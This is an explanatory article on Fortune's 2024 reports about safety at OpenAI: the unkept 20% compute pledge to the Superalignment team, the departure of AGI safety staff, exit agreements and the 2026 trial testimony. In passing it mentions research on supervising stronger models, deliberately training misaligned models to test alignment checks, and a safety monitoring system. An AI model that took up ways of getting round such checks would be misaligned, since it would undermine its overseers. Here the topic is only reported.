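# Fortune magazine's 2024 reporting on safety at OpenAI

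## OpenAI in 2024 and Fortune's coverage of it

In 2024 the American business magazine Fortune published several reports on safety at OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. In May it reported that one of OpenAI's safety teams never got the computing power the company had publicly promised it. In August it reported that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left. In September it reported that the nonprofit governing OpenAI was due to lose control of it, and in October that the company had launched its o1 model over the objections of staff. Most of Fortune's sources for these reports were anonymous. Their complaints are hard to understand without knowing how unusual a company OpenAI was.

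### A nonprofit in charge of a business

OpenAI says it started in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its charter, which dates from 2018 according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), commits it to making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fortune's reporters used the term more loosely. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, explained it as a single system as smart as any person, which is a somewhat different standard from OpenAI's economic one. Superintelligence, a more distant prospect, is a hypothetical AI system far more capable than any human.

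Some of OpenAI's researchers worked on these future systems rather than the current product. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) described their field, AGI safety, as the search for techniques that would keep a future AGI from causing a catastrophe. Goldman added that the same researchers had developed some of the most effective ways of stopping current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons, so the two kinds of safety work overlapped.

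OpenAI added a business in 2019 because of the cost of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). OpenAI (2019) said that it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, and that no existing legal structure let it raise that much while still serving its mission. It therefore created a hybrid, a "capped-profit" company called OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and any return above that went to the nonprofit. The cap for the first round of investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $1 million could take out at most $100 million.

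The nonprofit's board controlled the new company, and several rules protected that control. Every investor and employee signed paperwork accepting that the charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. In the 2024 stories, "nonprofit control" refers to this arrangement. OpenAI LP had about 100 employees at the time, and the announcement described its work as developing new AI technologies, "not commercial products".

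By 2024 OpenAI's structure had more layers. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains that the nonprofit owned a management company, which controlled the for-profit side. A holding company pooled the stakes of the nonprofit, employees and investors and was the majority owner of the capped-profit business, in which Microsoft had a minority economic interest. The nonprofit's board could decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's licences to the technology would end. An investor might understandably want a simpler structure. OpenAI has since turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public benefit it must pursue.

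### The firing and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as quoted in Futurism's *Under Oath*. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, chief scientist and director, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever, testifying in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, confirmed having written the board a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Republic World reported that he had spent about a year gathering the evidence. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) recounts that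 she told a staff meeting the board had informed her 12 hours before the announcement, and that some Altman loyalists thought she should have warned him. At the same meeting she promised to work for his return, and within days the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a veteran tech executive. Hundreds of employees threatened to quit. Sutskever said he regretted his part and signed a letter supporting Altman's reinstatement. Five days after the firing, Altman was back and several directors were leaving.

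It is still hard to say how far safety drove Altman's firing. Fortune (2024) wrote that Murati had reportedly warned the board of "a race to the bottom on safety", but under oath she spoke mainly about Altman's conduct. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she testified that he told one person one thing and another the opposite. Free Press Journal reported her testimony that she still backed his return because she feared the company would become unstable without him. Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired him, testified that there was no single cause and cited concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman disputed this portrayal in court. An outside law firm hired by a new board to investigate the firing had earlier found a breakdown of trust but no conduct that mandated his removal. KTVU's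 *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury in Musk's case sided with OpenAI, but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the verdict does not settle why the board fired Altman.

OpenAI grew from fewer than 800 employees at the time of Altman's firing to close to 1,800 by October 2024, by Kahn and colleagues' count. Many of the newcomers worked in product management, sales and other commercial jobs. In *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, Goldman (2024) attributed some of the year's trouble to a clash between these newcomers and longer-serving staff, who had come from AI research or the safety community and had joined a noncommercial lab.

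### Jan Leike's resignation

Sutskever never went back to work after the firing. Until then, he and Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher, had led the Superalignment team. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling superintelligence, and had promised it a fifth of the company's compute. On Tuesday, May 14, 2024, Sutskever announced his departure from OpenAI. Leike followed within hours, posting "I resigned" without giving reasons. Hetzner (2024) reported the story the next morning in *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*, and named three other safety staff who had already gone: Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking.

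Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on Friday, May 17. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking ...", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) put the latter complaint in their headline, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute.

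Sutskever left on better terms, at least in public. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and endorsed its leaders by name. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike in a joint reply and wrote that safety work had to keep pace with "the stakes of each new model". They put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make later, more powerful ones safe. This was close to the priority Leike had complained about, though they presented it as the sounder method.

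Leike's posts matter to everything Fortune published afterwards because they are signed testimony from someone who ran the team. But he did not say how much compute the team had asked for, how much it got, or who had turned down its requests. Fortune tried to supply those details in its reporting on the promise four days later.

### The reporters and their stories

Jeremy Kahn, Sharon Goldman and Kali Hays did most of the reporting, and together they wrote the October article on o1. Kahn is Fortune's AI editor and a co-author of its newsletter Eye on AI. Goldman, then an AI reporter at the magazine, had covered digital and business technology for more than a decade. Hays broke the restructuring news in *Sam Altman told OpenAI staff the company's non-profit corporate structure will change* (Hays, 2024). The article ends with a phone number on Signal, the encrypted messaging app, for OpenAI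 employees with information to share.

Fortune also republishes news agency stories, which are easily mistaken for its own reporting but can be identified by their bylines. Fortune's *OpenAI*, the magazine's running index of stories about the company, credits the September 12 story on the launch of o1 to "Rachel Metz and Bloomberg". Two stories on OpenAI's structure appeared on December 27. In one, Fortune (2024) followed up Hays's scoop from September. The other, *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk* (Ghaffary, 2024), came from Bloomberg. Both relied on a blog post from that day in which OpenAI (2024) set out its thinking, so they are not independent confirmations.

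| Date (2024) | Author | Claim | Kind of source | Whose reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 15 | Hetzner | Leike has followed Sutskever out of OpenAI | Public posts | Fortune |
| May 17 | Goldman and Kahn | Leike blames a preference for "shiny products" over safety | Leike's public posts | Fortune |
| May 21 | Kahn | The Superalignment team never got its promised compute | About six anonymous sources | Fortune |
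| May 23 | Goldman | The departures and scandals point to a crisis over direction | A named outside analyst and public posts | Fortune (analysis) |
| August 26 | Goldman | Nearly half of the AGI safety staff have left | Kokotajlo, on the record | Fortune |
| September 12 | Metz | OpenAI has released o1 | News of a product launch | Bloomberg |
| September 13 | Hays | Nonprofit control is set to end in 2025 | Two anonymous sources | Fortune |
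| October 1 | Kahn and colleagues | OpenAI released o1 over staff objections | Anonymous current and former employees, and others close to the company | Fortune |
| December 27 | Fortune | OpenAI has publicly confirmed the planned change | OpenAI's blog post | Fortune |
| December 27 | Ghaffary | OpenAI is weighing a more conventional company alongside a nonprofit arm | OpenAI's blog post | Bloomberg |

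None of these stories came from the Associated Press. Fortune ran AP stories later, in its coverage of the 2026 trial, including Ortutay and O'Brien's account of the testimony.

Even Fortune's original stories relied partly on other outlets. Goldman and Kahn took the news that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team from Bloomberg. Kahn and colleagues acknowledged that the Wall Street Journal had already reported parts of their account of the earlier launch of the model GPT-4o, and wrote that several sources had confirmed it to Fortune independently. Kahn's May 21 story wrongly gives Friday as the day Leike resigned; Hetzner had already reported the resignation on the Wednesday morning. The October article misquotes the board's reason for firing Altman as "not been completely candid". Neither error affects a main claim, but dates and quotations in these stories are worth checking against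 a second source.

### Why the sources would not be named

Kahn's sources for the May story feared losing their jobs, their vested equity, or both. Vested equity is the stake in a company that an employee has earned by staying long enough. Start-up staff often accept a lower salary in exchange for equity, as Business Insider noted, and at OpenAI it could be worth millions of dollars.

The agreement OpenAI gave people to sign when they left put that money at risk. Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox exposed it on May 17, the day of Leike's posts. In the passage Willison reproduces, Piper wrote that the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later spoke out, could lose all their vested equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes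 the documents, in which the employee agrees to keep the terms secret "now and forever". The secrecy clause probably helps explain why the practice had stayed out of the news. IT Brew (2024) suggested that the agreement might also explain why Sutskever and Leike had at first said so little about leaving.

Altman answered on X the next day. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reprints the post, in which he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", and promised to fix the paperwork. A few days later Vox published company documents from April 2023 that bore his signature and contained language on clawing back equity. The signature does not show that he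 had read the terms, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) included an apology from Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. Kahn's story had appeared two days earlier, so Kahn's sources had talked before OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel equity.

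The people who spoke for the October article were instead afraid of breaking the nondisclosure clauses in their employment or exit agreements, which cover confidential information whether or not it reflects badly on the company. OpenAI's retreat in May had not addressed these clauses, which Bloomberg noted are standard at many tech companies. By then, a former employee could call OpenAI reckless with less fear of losing equity, but might still hesitate to describe how it had tested a particular model. Hays did not say why the two sources for the September story were anonymous. They were passing on what Altman had said at a company-wide meeting.

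Readers cannot tell how close an anonymous source stood to the decisions or what grudge the source might hold. But the exit documents show that the sources' fear was well founded. Kokotajlo, the one insider who gave Fortune a major story under his own name, had been ready to give up equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth rather than sign the documents.

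## The May 2024 report on the 20% computing promise

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a post by the team's leaders, Sutskever and Leike. The computing promise appears twice in the post, in slightly different words, and much of the later argument about whether OpenAI kept it depends on the difference between the two wordings.

In the summary at the top of the post, Sutskever and Leike wrote that OpenAI was "starting a new team" and "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort", which on its own suggests that the compute was for the team. Further down, they wrote that "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" would go to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", or getting AI systems much smarter than humans to do what humans intend. They called the new team their "chief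 basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute". The longer version therefore committed the compute to work on the problem. The team was clearly the main candidate for it, but the post did not guarantee the team any particular share.

Both versions cover only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company bought ten times as many chips the next year, the pledge would not apply to them. Many readers missed this limit. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, told its newsletter subscribers that the team was "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". The South China Morning Post dropped the words "to date" when it paraphrased the pledge, which makes it sound as if future purchases counted too. A later article in Lawfare described the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, with no cut-off date. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed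 at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a tweet in which Leike stressed the size of the number: "20% of compute is not a small amount".

The team needed compute because it planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on "vast amounts of compute". It first had to find a way to train models on tasks too difficult for people to judge, check that the resulting model was aligned, and test those checks by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them. OpenAI hoped to solve the core technical problems in four years. The team would probably need the most compute late in the plan, once it had an automated researcher to run, which is relevant to how much it should have had by its first spring.

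### What the sources told Fortune

A few days before Kahn's article, TechCrunch had reported a team member's complaint that OpenAI often denied the team's requests for compute, which stopped the team from doing its work, according to a passage quoted in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI [updated]*, a forum post that tracked the resignations as they happened. By then, Leike had complained about compute under his own name.

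On May 21 Kahn added corroboration from about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work and described how the refusals happened. OpenAI sets compute budgets for its teams every quarter, and the sources said Superalignment's budget never came close to 20%. Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project can ask for "flex" compute, which is GPU capacity beyond their team's allotment. The sources said higher-ups routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions.

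McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's requests for comment, so the article does not include the company's side. OpenAI also did not immediately respond to Quartz, which summarised the story.

In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale version of humans supervising a superintelligence. But one of Kahn's sources said the shortage of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. This claim came from a single person, and Kahn did not describe the projects the team had to drop, so it is hard to judge how much research OpenAI lost.

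The sources disagreed about when the team's problems getting compute began. Five said that access got worse after the fight over Altman's firing in November 2023. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and after Thanksgiving he had no role in directing the team's work. One source disputed this and said the problems had existed from the start. All agreed that the team never received anything close to the promised amount.

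The timing affects how one judges OpenAI's sincerity. If the shortage began in November, a power struggle may have caused it, and the company could have meant what it said in July. If the lone dissenter is right, OpenAI was giving the team far too little computing power within months of announcing it, while Sutskever was still chief scientist and on the board. Both accounts could be partly right, since the team could have been short of computing power from the beginning and then received even less.

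### The end of the team

Kahn wrote that after Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. The article misdates the resignation to Friday, May 17, which makes these events seem closer together than they were.

OpenAI described the change more gently, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), saying that it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its research teams and had begun doing so "weeks ago". This is compatible with Kahn's account, because a company can start moving work around before it tells everyone that their team is closing. But if OpenAI's timing is right, it had started to break up its "chief basic research bet" before either of the team's leaders announced he was leaving, so the resignations would be a poor explanation for the decision.

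OpenAI could still keep the pledge after closing the team, since researchers elsewhere in the company could work on aligning superintelligence, but the pledge became much harder to check. While the team existed, its members could compare their quarterly budget with the promise. Once they were spread across the company, someone at OpenAI would have to decide which projects counted and add up the computing they used.

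### How much compute was 20%?

One source told Kahn that OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether it meant "20% each year for four years", "5% a year for four years", or perhaps 1% or 2% for the first three years, with most of the commitment left until the fourth. These interpretations give very different amounts of computing, and the gap grows once OpenAI starts buying more chips.

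Let C be the compute OpenAI would use in a year at its July 2023 level. Suppose, for illustration, that its compute use doubles each year, from C in the first year to 8C in the fourth. The percentages in the table are shares of OpenAI's total compute in each year.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, including later purchases | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3C |
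| 0.2C set aside every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.8C |
| 0.2C spread evenly over four years | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% | 0.6% | 0.2C |
| 0.2C in all, with 0.01C in each of the first three years | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 0.2C |

Many people thought OpenAI had promised the first row, but the words "secured to date" rule it out. It would take fifteen times as much compute as either of the bottom two. The second row seems the most natural reading of OpenAI's wording. Chips supply compute continuously, so a company that dedicates a fifth of its existing chips for four years is setting aside 0.2C every year. But "over the next four years" can also describe the period in which OpenAI would use a total of 0.2C, and then either of the last two rows would fit. If OpenAI's compute grew faster than in this example, the later percentages in those two rows would be smaller.

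Kahn's sources said the team never got anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023, which is the right base. On the second reading, OpenAI was therefore far behind in the first year. On the third, it might not have been behind at all, because the team could have received the scheduled 5% and still been nowhere near 20%. Kahn gave no figure for what the team actually received, so his article doesn't show whether OpenAI was behind on that reading. Under the last reading, even 1% would have been enough to keep the literal promise, though such a plan would have looked like neglect to anyone on the team in May 2024.

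### Did OpenAI break its promise?

According to the headline on Kahn's article, OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power "but never delivered". That wording suggests that the deadline had passed, when OpenAI was about ten and a half months into the four years. The article does make a good case, as far as is possible with anonymous sources and no documents, that the team had received far less than 20% and that senior executives had turned down its requests for more.

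Kahn also did not establish how much compute other teams were spending on superintelligence alignment, which would count under the longer version of the pledge. Nor did he report how often OpenAI refused flex requests from other teams. If GPUs were scarce and OpenAI was refusing everyone, the refusals would be weaker evidence that the leadership was neglecting safety in particular, though they would still be awkward for a company that had publicly reserved compute for this purpose.

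The innocent explanation requires OpenAI to have had a plan for spending the compute later, and there is little sign of one. If the company had meant to save most of the compute for the fourth year, it could easily have answered the team's requests with a schedule. Kahn's source said the team never even got a definition. Leike's complaint counts for more than an ordinary employee's would because he co-wrote the promise and presumably knew what he had meant by it. When he left, he said that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, though he did not say that OpenAI had broken the pledge. The company then closed the team. None of this proves that OpenAI would miss a 2027 deadline, but its behavior in May 2024 did not suggest that it was on track to meet one.

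A fair headline would make a narrower claim, that OpenAI had given its main superintelligence team much less compute than the company had led the public to expect, and had not told the team when it would get the rest. That is still a serious charge, because OpenAI had used the 20% figure to show how committed it was.

### The senators' question and OpenAI's answer

On July 22, 2024, Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, and four other senators sent Altman twelve questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. The first was whether OpenAI planned to honour the 20% pledge, with a footnote citing OpenAI's announcement and Kahn's article (U.S. Senate letter, 2024). The senators also asked what steps the company was taking to honour it or, if it did not plan to, what percentage of its computing resources it was using for safety research.

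The senators paraphrased the pledge loosely, as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for "research on AI safety". This left out superintelligence, the July 2023 cut-off and the four-year period, so OpenAI could answer about safety research in general rather than the specific pledge it had announced.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on July 31. He wrote that OpenAI had promised AI safety at least a fifth of the compute it "had secured", to be allocated over several years, and that it was still keeping this promise. The commitment, he added, was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", rather than to one team. In a post on X the next day, which NDTV reproduces, Altman likewise presented a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company" as something OpenAI had said the previous July. Because OpenAI answered yes to the senators' question,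 it did not have to give them a percentage.

OpenAI was right that it had not promised all the compute to one team. The 2023 announcement said that many teams would contribute, but to superintelligence alignment, which is a much narrower category than "safety efforts". Near the end of the announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on misuse, disinformation, bias and several other risks. That sentence does not mention compute, but the one that does dedicates it to superintelligence alignment, not ordinary product safety. If OpenAI could count its existing safety work on ChatGPT, the pledge might have required very little that was new.

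Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety commitments, called the reply "straightforward gaslighting". He argued that everyone he knew of, including people at OpenAI and close to it, had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team, though he admitted that he had not found a fully explicit statement from OpenAI saying so. He also objected to the reply's wording. The senators had asked about 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, and he thought few readers would notice that "had secured" limited the promise to what the company had a year earlier.

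Stein-Perlman later corrected himself on the main point, writing that the commitment was for superintelligence alignment, not for the Superalignment team. In his view, that still excluded the nearer-term work of OpenAI's safety and preparedness teams, as well as the work of its post-training team, which makes a model's answers more helpful and safer after its main training. He accepted that the literal promise might not require OpenAI to use any of the compute until 2027. But he thought the company had violated the spirit of the promise by denying the team both the compute and a plan for when it would get it.

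His correction strengthens the argument against OpenAI by basing it only on the purpose OpenAI wrote down, which the reply to the senators does not address. The original version depended on what people had assumed in 2023, and OpenAI could answer it by pointing to the line about many teams.

### Evidence since 2024

OpenAI does not appear to have published any accounting of the pledge. The reply to the senators did not include the information an accounting would need, which is how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, how much it has used for superintelligence alignment since then, and which projects count.

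Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she had worked on a separate team that studied the risks of AGI, and said she saw the company become less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. Under cross-examination she agreed that developing commercial AI products took a great deal of compute, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She was talking about the company's need for compute in general, and the newspaper's account includes nothing from her on how much Superalignment received. According to the same account, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband Superalignment. Axios and Kahn had both reported the team's end that May, so the later date is probably an error in her memory or in the newspaper's summary.

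Another 20% figure, easily confused with the pledge, appeared in August 2026. OpenAI said that a new system for monitoring its riskiest work added about 20% to the compute used by the work it covered, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This overhead is ongoing and applies to current work. It is unrelated to the compute OpenAI held in 2023, and Constantin does not report OpenAI counting it toward the pledge.

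But if OpenAI did count monitoring, as its reply to the senators seems to allow, a 20% overhead on work that uses C of compute would come to 0.2C, which is the entire pledge on the least demanding reading. In the doubling example, C is only an eighth of what OpenAI would use in the fourth year, so the company could then meet its commitment in a few months by monitoring its own models, without funding any new research on how to align a superintelligence. The more natural reading, 0.2C in each of the four years ending in July 2027, would require four times as much. Under the 2023 wording, monitoring would count only as far as it helped to solve the alignment problem.

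## The August 2024 report on departing safety staff

Three months after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. Kokotajlo had been a governance researcher at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. In the interview, which Goldman published on August 26, he said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained.

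### How good was the count?

Both of Kokotajlo's figures are approximate. If OpenAI started with 28 to 32 of these people and had 15 to 17 left, it lost between 39% and 53% of them, so "nearly half" is a fair summary. But the count came from Kokotajlo alone, who had left OpenAI four months earlier, and Goldman did not publish a list. Kokotajlo still had friends doing AGI safety work there, who may have helped him keep track.

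Goldman named eight people who had left: the cofounder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Sutskever and Leike make ten. Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner, who had all left by May, would bring the total to 13. That is close to 14, but Goldman did not say which of these people Kokotajlo had counted.

The starting figure of 30 is harder to reconcile with other reporting. Kahn reported that the Superalignment team still had roughly 25 members when OpenAI closed it. Adding Sutskever and Leike makes 27, so a total of 30 would include only about three other people. Yet Kokotajlo himself worked in governance, and OpenAI also had an AGI Readiness team, which studied how the company and society should prepare for AGI. Kokotajlo may have left out some people who arguably belonged in the group. If the group had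 40 members, 14 departures would be 35% of it.

Kokotajlo counted people by the subject they worked on, regardless of their team. After OpenAI closed Superalignment, some of its members moved to other teams where they could do similar work. Goldman did not report how many had moved, or how Kokotajlo counted anyone who stayed at OpenAI but stopped working on AGI safety.

The 30 people Kokotajlo counted were also only part of OpenAI's safety staff. In May, after Sutskever and Leike had left, Fortune (2024) wrote that "many dozens" of employees were still working on AI safety. Some of them worked on the safety of current models, and Kokotajlo's count did not include them.

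Goldman also gave no figure for new hires. If OpenAI had recruited 14 new AGI safety researchers over the summer, it would have had as many people doing the work as before, even after losing 47% of the old group. The loss of experienced staff would still matter.

Some turnover is normal at a start-up, and *End of an Era*, an October 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete, provides a rough comparison. It looked at four papers from 2019 and 2020 co-written by Miles Brundage, the head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. Of the 29 OpenAI authors on those papers, five were still at the company. If the others had left at a steady rate over five years, that would be about 30% a year, compared with Kokotajlo's 47% in about eight months. The sample is small, may count some people twice, and includes several who left to found the rival company Anthropic. Still, it suggests that turnover in 2024 was high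 even for OpenAI.

### Kokotajlo's explanation

Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated. "I think it’s just people sort of individually giving up," he told Goldman. He could not speak for everyone who had left, but he suspected that they shared his belief that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the company's communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what was considered appropriate to publish.

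His own doubts began before the board fired Altman in November 2023. Three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats in that crisis, which "sort of sealed the deal" for him. He said he had no access to what happened behind the scenes afterwards, but it felt as if Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power".

This explanation is less certain than the count because it depends on the motives of people who mostly had not spoken. Leike's resignation posts fit it well, as do the comments of Wu, who left in July and told Vox in September that the original nonprofit had been "disempowered", in a passage Obsolete quotes. Schulman's case is less clear. He went to Anthropic, as Leike had, and Kahn and colleagues reported that he wanted to focus on safety research and "hands on technical work". He may have given up on OpenAI, or he may just have had a better offer. Goldman reported no reasons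 for the other six.

On August 27, a day after publishing the report, Fortune added a statement from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said the company was proud of its record and called its AI systems the "most capable and safest". The spokesperson agreed that "rigorous debate" about AI's risks was crucial and said OpenAI would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Fortune left in a line later in the article saying that OpenAI had not responded. The company did not dispute Kokotajlo's number or offer its own. That doesn't confirm the count, though only OpenAI could easily have corrected it.

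Goldman also noted that OpenAI had set up a safety and security committee in May and had just appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. Kokotajlo was more worried about groupthink among the staff who remained. He argued that employees who stand to gain if their company wins the race to AGI will tend to conclude that its winning would be good for humanity.

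Goldman also cited Google Brain cofounder Andrew Ng, Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, as researchers who considered the threat to humanity overhyped. According to the article, they thought AGI was still decades away and AI could help with dangers they considered real, such as climate change and future pandemics. If they were right, OpenAI could lose these safety researchers without much danger to the public, though that wouldn't change how many had left.

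### The dispute over SB 1047

Ng, Li and LeCun's camp also feared that the focus on AGI risk would lead to laws that stifled innovation. Their example was SB 1047, a California bill to put guardrails on the development and use of the most powerful AI models. The legislature expected to hold its final vote that week. OpenAI opposed the bill. A week before the interview appeared, Kokotajlo and Saunders had written to the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, that OpenAI's complaints "do not seem in good faith".

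Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 was in some sense "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He said the plan was for OpenAI and others in the industry to evaluate the long-term risks of AGI, then make voluntary commitments about what to do if their models crossed dangerous thresholds. Legislators could then use the results as a template for regulation. On this view, the plan was supposed to lead to roughly the kind of regulation SB 1047 proposed.

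Goldman did not report OpenAI's objections to the bill, so readers could not judge whether the company made them in good faith. Kokotajlo was campaigning against OpenAI's position when he gave the interview, so his interpretation of the departures warrants some caution. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29.

### How the claim grew

Other writers soon broadened Kokotajlo's claim. On September 25, Brice (2024), in *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down*, wrote that OpenAI had lost nearly half the members of "a key company AI safety team", without naming a source. Kokotajlo had not been describing a single team. The next day Hetzner (2024), in *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*, credited Kokotajlo but reported him as saying that half of the company's "AI safety staff" had left, dropping both "nearly" and "AGI". Business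 Insider similarly wrote that about half of the people focused on AI safety had left.

On October 1, Kahn and colleagues stated as fact that nearly half of OpenAI's "safety researchers" had resigned in the previous six months, without mentioning Kokotajlo. Goldman, one of the three authors, knew about the original estimate. On October 24, Meyer (2024) went further in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, writing that by August it "had become clear" that around half of the "safety-focused staff" had departed. Neither article gave new evidence for the figure.

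Obsolete identified the group of employees correctly but overstated the proportion who had left, saying Fortune had reported the loss of "more than half". A page on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, correctly says that 14 of about 30 left, but describes the group as OpenAI's safety researchers in general.

Omitting "AGI" distorts the claim most. If 75 people worked on safety of every kind, which would be consistent with "many dozens", fourteen departures would be 19% of them. The broader claim could be true only if people working on the safety of current products were leaving at a similar rate, and Kokotajlo never said they were.

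### Brundage and Campbell

On October 23, 2024, Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years and that the company was disbanding the AGI Readiness team. He wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He thought it reasonable for companies to put some limits on publication, and had helped write OpenAI's own policies, but said that "for me the constraints have become too much".

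This is good support for Kokotajlo's complaint about publishing, and it came from Brundage, who was on friendly terms with OpenAI. Altman had commented on a draft of his farewell post. According to Meyer, OpenAI had offered Brundage funding, compute credits and early access to models, but he had not decided whether accepting would compromise his independence. Meyer also reported that some of Brundage's policy work had earlier passed to newer executives, including Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. That fits what Kokotajlo had said about the growing influence of lobbying and communications.

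Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, but he still encouraged people to work at OpenAI. Obsolete speculated that he might have softened his criticism to avoid scaring off safety-minded recruits. Meyer wondered whether Brundage's team losing its economists to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, had finally led him to leave.

The rest of the team was to move to other parts of the company, with some projects going to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. The Mendocino Voice reported that Rosie Campbell, a member of the AGI Readiness team, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the team's staff could look for other jobs at OpenAI. She said she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, so she left. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reported that about half the team left rather than take another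 job at the company.

Campbell's "half" referred to one team, whose size the court reports do not give, and to departures that mostly came after Kokotajlo's interview, so it does not confirm his. But her testimony is sworn evidence that OpenAI kept losing people who worked on AGI risk, and that offers of a transfer did not keep many of them. She also described a shift from research to products, which fits his explanation. She testified that when she joined, it was "common for people to talk about AGI and safety issues", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

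Musk's lawyers called Campbell, but some of her answers were awkward for Musk. She said that xAI, his AI company, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. She also said she had signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return because she feared that OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. These answers suggest that she was not simply trying to hurt OpenAI.

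### OpenAI's safety staff in 2025 and 2026

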